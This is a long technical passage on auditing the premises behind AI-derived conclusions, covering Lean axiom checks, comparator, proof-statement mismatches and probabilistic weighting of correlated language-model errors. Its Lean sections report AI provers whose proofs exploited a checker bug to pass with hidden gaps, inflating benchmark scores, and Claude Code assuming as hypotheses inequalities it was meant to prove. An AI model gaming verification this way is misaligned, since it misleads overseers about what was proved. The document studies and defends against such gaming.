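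Leaving a whole alternative derivation out of the record, such as the one through m2, is less dangerous than leaving out a premise that a derivation needs. In the first case, the program withdraws the alert too early, but someone may notice that it is missing and ask why, or re-run the rules and get it back. In the second, the program keeps a conclusion that has lost its support, and that conclusion looks exactly like a supported one.

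Copies cause the same problem. Suppose a program has saved its conclusion that the level of A is raised in the patient's record, without the source. When the database refutes m1 and m2, the program withdraws its own conclusion, but the saved copy has no link to either premise, so it stays in the record and looks like a given fact. De Kleer stresses that two copies of the same statement must share a single node. This is easy within one program but difficult across a hospital's many databases.

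Where possible, a program should take the links between premises and conclusions from the derivation instead of asking a model to list them. A rule engine can record every fact that each rule used. The record will omit only what nobody wrote down as a premise, such as an assumption about a patient's kidneys.

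## Auditing the assumptions of a machine-checked proof

When Lean accepts a theorem, it stores the whole proof, which names every earlier theorem, definition and axiom the proof uses. Anyone with the files can trace a theorem back to its axioms with a single command. But that command does not list premises in the theorem's own statement, and a language model can put a premise there as easily as in an axiom.

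### What the kernel certifies

People and models usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". The tactics produce a proof term, a formal expression that spells out every step. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks that the term proves the statement. A bug in a tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects faulty terms.

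According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, if the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. A theorem can therefore depend on an axiom that its own file never mentions.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. It looks up everything that the theorem's statement and proof mention, then everything that those items mention, and continues through the imported files until it finds nothing new. It does not list axioms that a file declares but the proof never uses.

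Most theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, depend on at most three axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext` | If two statements imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other. |
| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, we can pick one, even with no method for finding it. |
| `Quot.sound` | If we group objects by a relation, related objects become equal. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 become the same number. |

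Together they imply that every statement is either true or false. The reference calls all three benign, and most mathematicians use the principles behind them without comment.

Other entries need a closer look. Lean turns the placeholder `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove any statement. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof of the theorem or of something it depends on has a gap.

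Another kind of entry comes from *native evaluation*. The kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds the result as an axiom. The theorem then depends on Lean's compiler and on every fast routine that a library substitutes for a slower definition. If one of those routines gives a different result from the definition it replaces, someone can use the mismatch to prove a false statement.

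Up to Lean 4.28, a single axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler` covered all such calculations. Since Lean 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so the axiom list shows which results a theorem takes from the compiler. An audit script that searches only for the old name will miss the new axioms. Flagging every axiom except the three standard ones is safer.

Anything else on the list is an axiom that somebody added. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, Jason Rute accepts that an author might isolate an important earlier result as an axiom if it is too hard to formalize, but he warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The list gives only the axioms' names, so a reader also has to look up what each one states.

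The list gives the axioms used by one proof, so in de Kleer's terms it is a single environment rather than a label. Another proof of the same theorem might need fewer axioms.

### The `apply?` failure

The tactic `apply?` searches for a library theorem that would complete the current step. In Lean 4.9.0, released in 2024, a failed search sometimes closed the step with `sorry` and gave no warning. Because `sorry` did not appear in the proof's text, software that compiled the proof and searched for that word counted the proof as complete.

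In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited this bug and were therefore invalid. Niels Voss recounts this history in the discussion that Rute started. He recalls that Lean 4.13.0 fixed the bug by accident, and adds that `#print axioms` would have caught the invalid proofs.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much such proofs can inflate a score. They ran the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, using two methods. In one, the model wrote complete proofs independently, and in the other, a search program guided it through intermediate goals. They then removed every proof that depended on `sorryAx`.

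| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one. More attempts give a system more chances to find a flaw in the checker, so the unaudited scores exaggerate the benefit of extra computation.

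These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, a later version than the one Voss believes fixed the bug. Either the fix was incomplete, or the evaluation software ignored a warning that Lean had started to give again. Either way, the gap still appeared in the axiom list. Vamshi and Yang ran the same check on every successful proof by three models on four benchmarks and found `sorryAx` only in this model's PutnamBench proofs.

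Published proofs did better in an audit reported in *ProofGate*. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked 635 proofs for miniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, against two lists of permitted axioms. Only the looser list allowed native evaluation.

| Prover | Proofs | Passed the looser check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

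The 11 exceptions all used `native_decide`, so they rely on the compiler as well as the kernel, though they may still be correct. A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit, because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Someone who only counted the files or read the accompanying paper, which does not mention this explicitly, would have missed it.

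### Assumptions that the list leaves out

The last step of the drug example can be written in Lean in several ways. Here `opaque` declares a statement without revealing its content.

```
opaque Raised : Prop   -- the patient has a raised level of A
opaque Narrow : Prop   -- A has a narrow safety margin
def Alert : Prop := Raised ∧ Narrow

axiom m3 : Narrow
theorem alert_1 (h : Raised) : Alert := ⟨h, m3⟩

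theorem alert_2 (h : Raised) (h3 : Narrow) : Alert := ⟨h, h3⟩

class DrugFacts : Prop where
  margin : Narrow
theorem alert_3 [DrugFacts] (h : Raised) : Alert :=
  ⟨h, DrugFacts.margin⟩

#print axioms alert_1   -- depends on axioms: [m3]
#print axioms alert_2   -- does not depend on any axioms
#print axioms alert_3   -- does not depend on any axioms
```

All three theorems rely on the model's premise that A has a narrow safety margin, but only the first list includes it. In `alert_2` the premise is a hypothesis. In `alert_3` it belongs to a *type class*, which is a named bundle of definitions or conditions that Lean tries to supply automatically. A structure can hold a premise in the same way. If the type `Drug` includes a proof that the safety margin is narrow, a theorem about every `Drug` covers only drugs with a narrow margin, much as the type `Domain` concealed the condition "nonempty"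 in an earlier example. (The raised level, h, is also a hypothesis in all three theorems, so none of the lists includes it.)

Lean's output is logically correct. The theorem `alert_2` states that *if* the level is raised and the margin is narrow, the alert holds. That conditional is true whatever A's margin is, so it needs no axiom. The mistake is to read it as a proof that the alert holds. Deriving the alert requires a proof of `Narrow`, and if that proof is an axiom, it appears in the new theorem's list of axioms.

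A hypothesis is safer than an axiom in one way, because contradictory hypotheses make only their own theorem vacuous, whereas contradictory axioms can be used to prove any statement in the development. But a reader who sees a clean axiom list may not read the hypotheses, and some may not be on the theorem's own line, since a `variable` declaration higher in the file can add hypotheses to the theorems below it. Rute mentions inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way to make a bad proof look believable. The command `#check` prints the full statement, including these hypotheses, but it shows only the name of a type class, not the conditions inside it.

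If developers reward a model for avoiding nonstandard axioms but let it edit the theorem statement, it can get the reward by turning an axiom into a hypothesis. Claude Code did something similar when it took as hypotheses inequalities it was supposed to prove. A direct remedy is to keep the model from changing the statement.

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a mathematical function that should show that a control system, such as one in a robot or aircraft, is stable or avoids unsafe states. A program then works out the conditions that the function must satisfy. When a condition goes to Lean, the definitions, hypotheses and statement stay fixed, and the model can write only the proof. The system rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

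LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 problems. For 22 of those, solvers alone left at least one condition undecided. In the worked example, solvers settle three of the four conditions and Lean settles the fourth, so an axiom list would cover only the fourth. The other three depend on the solvers' verdicts.

### Testing the axiom list automatically

A development can change after an audit, so *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, makes the audit part of the build. For each of its 56 declarations, a test compares the output of `#print axioms` with a stored copy. If a later edit introduces `sorry` or a new axiom, the build fails.

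The paper's theorem concerns games in which players do best if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. It relies on the outside assumption that a statement of a player's intentions reflects what the player really intends. The paper puts this assumption in a type class called `TrustedOracle`, so all 56 tests pass without listing it.

The paper states the assumption openly and gives one example that satisfies the type class and one that does not. The first shows that the condition can be satisfied, so the theorem is not vacuous, and the second shows that the condition is not automatically true. These are useful tests for any assumption inside a type class, though they cannot show that a real source of such statements is honest.

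An exact test can also fail when nothing important has changed. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers whose list of axioms gained `Classical.choice` between Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0. Neither the file nor the theorem's meaning had changed, but the new version of Lean found a different library proof for one step. A failed test is a reason to look at what changed, but it doesn't prove that there is a mistake.

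### From editor marks to comparator

The reference recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Each check in the table also protects against the problems in the rows above it.

| Check | What it adds | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished steps and explicit `sorry` in the current theorem, and ordinary bugs in tactics | Honest libraries with no gaps or unsound axioms |
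| `#print axioms` | Catches gaps and custom axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | Honest libraries |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that a program added without the kernel's approval | Well-formed stored files, and code that has not changed the statement's meaning |
| comparator | Catches actively malicious proofs and changes to the statement | A correct reference statement, a secure sandbox, and no bug shared by all the checkers it uses |

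A theorem can have blue marks even if an earlier theorem it uses ends in `sorry`, so the second check, `#print axioms`, is necessary. The third check, lean4checker, is necessary because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. In 2023, Jannis Limperg wrote a program of this kind that produced a proof of a false statement, and `#print axioms` did not flag it. After the build, lean4checker reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again, so a theorem that skipped the kernel during the build has to pass it.

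However, lean4checker checks whatever theorem the files contain, so it does not detect whether the code changed the meaning of a symbol such as "+" before stating the theorem. It is also useless if a malicious program took over the computer during the build.

Comparator addresses both problems. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate *challenge file*, with `sorry` as the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the proof's code can do. It then exports the result, checks outside the sandbox that the statement matches the challenge, and replays the proof with Lean's kernel or an independent checker, or both. The independent checker nanoda is written in a different programming language from the kernel, so the two are less likely to share a mistake.

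Comparator also prevents the problem that `alert_2` illustrates. The challenge fixes every hypothesis, so a model that adds one has proved a different statement, and comparator rejects the proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses comparator to verify submissions.

Using two checkers makes an undetected false proof less likely but does not rule it out. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to prove anything, but the bug did not affect comparator. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did affect comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Developers have fixed these bugs.

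### Checking that the theorem is the one announced

None of these tools can check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its version subtracts the even number from the sum of two primes and requires the result to be 0, but this subtraction also gives 0 whenever the sum is too small. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even number from 6 upward. The proof needs no added axioms, and all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator accepted it.

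A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which can take far more work than reading a list of axioms. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups.

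The post considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is a good argument against many errors, because if a definition describes the wrong group, the real group is usually missing from the list, and the theorem becomes false and unprovable. But if a definition is too loose and includes extra groups, the theorem becomes weaker and may still be provable.

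Sometimes the Lean code does not state the main result. The post counts around 38 such cases among 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Even a clean axiom list for the corollary would not show whether the conjecture is proved.

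*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) proposes extracting the main theorem and the definitions it needs into a small template. People inspect the template, and software checks that the full project proves exactly what the template states. Rute also suggests testing each definition with theorems that only the intended object satisfies, which a model could help prove. People would have much less to read than the full project, though the template for the classification of finite simple groups would still have thousands of lines.

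A committee of five experts examined OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal treatment.

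By the end of the month, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

An existence theorem can be too weak even if it has no extra hypotheses. It asserts that something with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, the wrong object can satisfy it. For example, a proof that some number is greater than 10 does not prove that there is a prime greater than 10. The axiom list would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in the theorem's conclusion. The committee found the weakness by comparing the statement with the physics, and considers this comparison the hard part of the review, since a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid.

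### Turning sources into axioms

In pure mathematics, a good axiom list usually contains only the three standard axioms. For claims about the world, a longer list can be more useful if each additional entry names a source. As a small example, the list for the theorem `alert_1` includes m3 because m3 was declared as an axiom.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, builds a system called EG-VAR on this idea. It answers questions about tables of data as follows:

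1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal in Lean.
2. The model requests tool calls, such as reading a cell or adding up a column. Ordinary software runs the tools and writes each result into the Lean file as an axiom.
3. The model proposes an answer and a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the system marks the answer as verified. Otherwise the model can try again, up to a limit, after which the system abstains.

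A tool result describes only what a table contains, for example that a cell in the column "state" contains "alabama". Further axioms, called *lifts*, connect such results to claims about the world, for example that Alabama has the highest rate of new HIV infections. Each table has its own lifts, prepared in advance, and the model cannot add axioms itself.

A proof passes the audit only if every axiom it uses is a standard Lean axiom, a fixed EG-VAR axiom, a recorded tool result, or an approved lift. Ren proves that if a proof passes, every tool result it uses comes from an actual tool call. An auditor can recheck the Lean file without running the model. But EG-VAR does not run the full audit while it answers questions, so someone has to run the separate script afterwards.

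Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, chosen to be unambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone, 114 (95%) with the same tools as EG-VAR, and all 120 with EG-VAR. This comparison favours EG-VAR, because the formal goals were prepared in advance with the right interpretation of each question, whereas the model with tools had to interpret the question itself.

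In another test, Ren changed the tables to contradict well-known facts. EG-VAR followed the altered table every time. With tools but no proof, Sonnet did so in 16 of 20 cases with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle ones, and gave the real-world answer in the rest. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, followed the table in all 40 cases with tools alone. The benefit of requiring a proof therefore depends on the model, and 20 questions per test are too few to measure it precisely.

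When a model had to write the formal goals too, the results were less impressive.

| Outcome on 120 questions | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Formal goal misstated the question | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Question was ambiguous | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Benchmark's answer was wrong | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| System abstained or gave up | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Sonnet misstated the goal on four questions and Opus on two. An axiom list cannot reveal this error, because the tool results can all be genuine even when the theorem does not match the question. Ren explicitly excludes this problem from EG-VAR's guarantee, along with faulty source data and incorrect lifts.

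The lifts deserve particular attention because they are rules that a language-model pipeline produced for these tests, though they appear in the list beside results from reliable tools. If a lift misstates what a column means, every answer that uses it can be wrong, and Lean will still accept the proofs. But because the lifts are on the list, a person can check one and then rely on it for every later question about the same table.

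## Weighting conclusions by the reliability of model-supplied premises

A list of axioms or assumptions doesn't show how reliable each premise is. The alert's label in the drug example lists m1 and m2 in the same way, even if m1 is fairly reliable and m2 is little better than a guess. A program can instead give each premise a reliability score and calculate how strongly the premises together support the conclusion.

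### ProbLog and the alert

ProbLog extends Prolog by letting facts have probabilities. Here is the drug example with invented probabilities of 0.8 for m1, 0.5 for m2 and 0.9 for m3. The symbol `:-` means "if", and facts without a number are certain.

```
takes(a).  takes(b).  breaks_down(e, a).

0.8::blocks(b, e).             % m1
0.5::slows_excretion(b, a).    % m2
0.9::narrow_margin(a).         % m3

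raised(a) :- takes(a), takes(b), breaks_down(e, a), blocks(b, e).
raised(a) :- takes(a), takes(b), slows_excretion(b, a).
alert     :- raised(a), narrow_margin(a).
```

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) explains what such a program means. A *choice* fixes which of the uncertain facts are true. ProbLog treats these facts as independent, so the probability of a choice is the product of p for each true fact and 1 − p for each false one. The rules then determine everything else, so each choice gives one complete *world*. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which the program can derive it. This approach, the *distribution semantics*, goes back to David Poole and Taisuke Sato.

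| m1 | m2 | m3 | Weight | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Yes |
| False | True | True | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Yes |
| False | False | True | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 | No |
| Either | Either | False | 0.10 in total | No |

The alert's probability is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.81. A shorter calculation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), since the alert needs m3 and at least one of m1 and m2.

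If the hospital's new database refutes m1, the probability of m1 becomes 0 and the probability of the alert falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A truth-maintenance system would keep the alert in both cases, without showing that its support has nearly halved.

The derivations through m1 and m2 both use m3, so both fail if m3 is false. The first has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the second has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.28 × 0.55 = 0.846 that at least one succeeds. This is too high because it allows m3 to be true in one derivation and false in the other.

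Substituting the premises' probabilities into the alert's provenance polynomial, m1m3 + m2m3, gives 1.17, the expected number of successful derivations. To get the probability that at least one derivation succeeds, we subtract 0.36, the probability that both do.

### What happens when premises are not independent

Rückschloß and Weitkämper discuss the *maximum-entropy principle*, which is to choose the probability distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to what we know. If we know only the three probabilities, that distribution makes the facts independent, which is a reasonable argument for assuming independence. But here we also know that the same language model wrote all three premises.

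If we assume nothing about how the premises depend on each other, the alert's probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.7 if m1 is true whenever m2 is true or m3 is false. It is 0.9 if at least one of m1 and m2 is true whenever m3 is true.

Errors in premises from the same model are more likely to be positively than negatively correlated. In the extreme case, m2 is true only when m1 is, and m1 only when m3 is. The alert's probability is then 0.8, almost the same as under independence, because two effects nearly cancel. The second derivation no longer adds to the probability of a raised level, which drops from 0.9 to 0.8. But the probability that m1 and m3 are both true rises from 0.72 to 0.8. In general, positively correlated errors make a conclusion less probable if it has several alternative derivations, and more probable if it needs several premises at once.

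The effect is much larger when somebody refutes a premise. Suppose m1 and m2 have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no association and 1 means they are always true or false together, and m3 is independent of both. The alert's probability starts at about 0.76. When we learn that m1 is false, the probability of m2 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and that of the alert falls to 0.18. A ProbLog program that sets m1 to 0 but leaves m2 at 0.5 would give the alert a probability of 0.45. So when a model turns out to be wrong about drug B, its other statements about drug B deserve less trust too.

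### Evidence that errors coincide

Errors may coincide because they share a cause. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models get a factual question wrong, they often name something better known than the right answer, such as a famous director who did not make the film in question, or something that frequently appears alongside the subject of the question. A model that confuses drug B with a better-known related drug could therefore get both m1 and m2 wrong.

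One error can also lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The ratio rose with size, to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), however, found only weak dependence between successive unfaithful sentences in its benchmark. That conclusion rests on overlapping confidence intervals, which may also mean there was too little data to detect a moderate effect. Asking for each premise in a separate call should prevent one written error from prompting another, but would not remove a misconception that affects several premises.

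A second model would help more if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

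P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for model outputs, after adjusting for a tendency to answer "yes". At that correlation, both checkers would accept 8%.

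Choosing a checker from another model family did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lower correlation has a limited effect because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how accurate each checker is.

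Adding more models has limited value as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence would predict 99.99%. The result was similar, at 2.5 effective judges, on a task that involves abduction, where the judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a story. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

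If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer has a 94% probability of being right, as calculated earlier. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the probability falls to 87%. None of these studies measured the correlation between different premises that one model writes for a solver, so the 0.3 used for m1 and m2 is only an illustration.

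### Datalog with correlated inputs

*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, a probabilistic version of the database rule language Datalog that can calculate with partial knowledge about correlation. The user declares which input facts may be correlated and adds any known conditional probabilities. Praline treats the probability of each combination of correlated facts as an unknown, turns the user's information into constraints on these unknowns, and finds the smallest and largest probabilities the conclusion can have.

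For the alert, the unknowns are the weights of the eight possible worlds. Working the problem by hand shows how each extra piece of knowledge narrows the range:

| What we know besides the three probabilities | Range for the alert |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| m3 is independent of m1 and m2 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| In addition, m1 and m2 are not negatively correlated | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| All three are independent | 0.81 |

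In the third row, full independence gives the highest possible value. Someone who thinks the model's errors about drug B probably coincide should therefore read 0.81 as an upper limit.

Wrongly assuming independence can also produce a number that is far too low. In a toy diagnosis program by Wang and colleagues, 3% of people have an abnormal heart trace and 2% have a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If the program treats these as independent, it estimates a 0.07% probability of heart disease for a patient with chest pain. But the program also states that 90% of patients with chest pain and high troponin have an abnormal trace. Once Praline takes this into account, the estimate is between 1.5% and 2.1%. The main rule needs both test results, and correlation makes them about thirty times as likely to occur together. (The figures are illustrative and have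 no clinical meaning.)

Finding the exact range is slow for large programs, so Praline also has a faster method, which starts with loose bounds and tightens them until they are within a margin the user chooses. It worked on programs with hundreds of thousands of facts.

### Weights that are not probabilities

A simpler scheme rates each derivation by its weakest premise and each conclusion by its best derivation. Possibilistic logic combines degrees of certainty this way. The derivation through m1 gets 0.8 and the one through m2 gets 0.5, so the alert gets 0.8. If the database shows that m1 is false, the alert drops to 0.5. The scheme needs only a ranking of the premises, and using m3 in two derivations doesn't distort the rating.

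The weakest-premise rule ignores how many premises a derivation needs. It gives 0.9 to a derivation from twenty premises rated 0.9, but if the premises are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is only 12%. The rule gives the right probability when the premises fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, which is why it also gave 0.8 in the extreme case above. For most sets of premises, the right probability is probably between the rule's value and the value calculated by assuming independence.

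Intervals are useful when nobody can defend a single probability for a premise. Suppose m1 is between 0.6 and 0.9, m2 between 0.3 and 0.7, and m3 between 0.8 and 0.95. The alert's probability is then between about 0.58 and 0.92 if the premises are independent, and between 0.4 and 0.95 if we assume nothing about dependence. If the hospital wants to show any alert with a probability above 0.3, it would show this one despite the wide ranges, because both lie entirely above 0.3.

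Trust levels rank the sources of premises. A hospital might put its drug database at the top, statements with a supporting passage in the middle, and statements from a model's memory at the bottom. A contradiction counts against the lowest-ranked premise that contributed to it. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) uses numerical weights for a similar purpose. In its example, Jo is a resident bird according to one source and a migratory bird according to another, and a fixed rule prevents any bird from being both. With weights of 2 and 1 for the two sources, the program gives Jo a 67% probability of being a resident bird, 24% of being a migratory bird, and 9% of being neither. Jo therefore has a 91% probability of being a bird, even though the sources contradict each other.

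But a weight of 2 doesn't correspond to any fixed probability. If the first source's statement were the only uncertain one in the program, the same weight would give it a probability of 88%. Whoever assigns the weights has to look at the whole program to see what probabilities they imply. Lee and Wang show that ProbLog is a special case of their language in which the weights translate directly into the stated probabilities.

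Finally, a system can assign a penalty to each premise it adds and prefer the derivation with the lowest total. OpenIKLR's request for few premises amounts to an equal penalty for each one, under which the two derivations of the alert tie at two premises each. If the penalty is instead −ln p for a premise of probability p, the derivation through m1 totals 0.33 and the one through m2 totals 0.80, so the system picks the one through m1. If the premises are independent, this method always selects the single most probable derivation, but it doesn't count the second derivation as additional support for the alert.

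### Token probabilities and OrLog

All of these methods need numbers or rankings as input. The easiest to obtain is the probability that a model gives to its next word. ARGOS uses this probability only to decide whether to admit a rule, while *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) passes it to ProbLog.

OrLog answers searches such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A search engine finds 20 candidates, and a language model splits the query into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". For each candidate and each statement, a model is asked whether the statement is true or false, and OrLog computes

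score = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

where z_True and z_False are the model's raw scores for the two words. ProbLog combines the results and ranks the candidates. Suppose a candidate scores 0.95 for being a museum, 0.9 for Paris, 0.05 for Amsterdam and 0.2 for art. ProbLog gives it 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) × 0.8 ≈ 0.69. Independence again introduces a small error here, because it allows a 4.5% chance that the museum is in both cities.

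The table shows how often the top result was correct over 1,727 queries, using Llama 3.3 70B and the better of two search engines.

| Method | Model sees only the candidate's name | Model also sees a Wikipedia description |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Model judges the whole query | 19.2% | 26.3% |
| OrLog | 16.1% | 30.8% |

With descriptions, OrLog did best, and its advantage was largest on queries with "or", which the model tended to treat as "and". Without descriptions, it did worse than leaving the search results in their original order. Hoveyda and colleagues attribute the worse result to poorly calibrated scores. (Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, statements that score 0.8 are true 80% of the time.) They call the scores plausibility estimates and stress that these are not strictly probabilities. The experiment also tested only the ranking of candidates,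 which can be good even if every score is much too high. If an alert displays a score such as "81%", that number has to be accurate.

The results suggest that a program should look up a passage about drug B before it asks a model to score m1. Retrieval can't fix a wrong passage, though, and two passages that copy the same source are not independent evidence.

A score that works in one setting can also mislead in another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 model with its written reasoning switched on and off. A higher probability for the answer's words meant that the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

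### Repeated sampling and related questions

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. This detects guesses that vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But this method can't detect an error that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all have the same meaning and are all wrong. Counting answers would give a premise with such an error a probability of 1.

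Written reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the rate for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 38% to 51% when reasoning was on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so these results are not a reason to switch it off, but agreement between samples does less to rule out the errors that remain.

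Althoubi also tried to improve on a simple majority vote by giving more weight to confident answers. None of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model did significantly better. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

Sampling is least effective at detecting errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti measured *semantic entropy*, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that came straight after another than for the first in a series. Once a model has written that B blocks E, it can state the consequences with little variation.

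Even right answers can be less secure than repeated sampling suggests. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They propose a score that also depends on how well the model answers related questions:

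score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, its score is √0.36 = 0.6. For m1, the related questions might ask what else enzyme E breaks down or what kind of drug B is.

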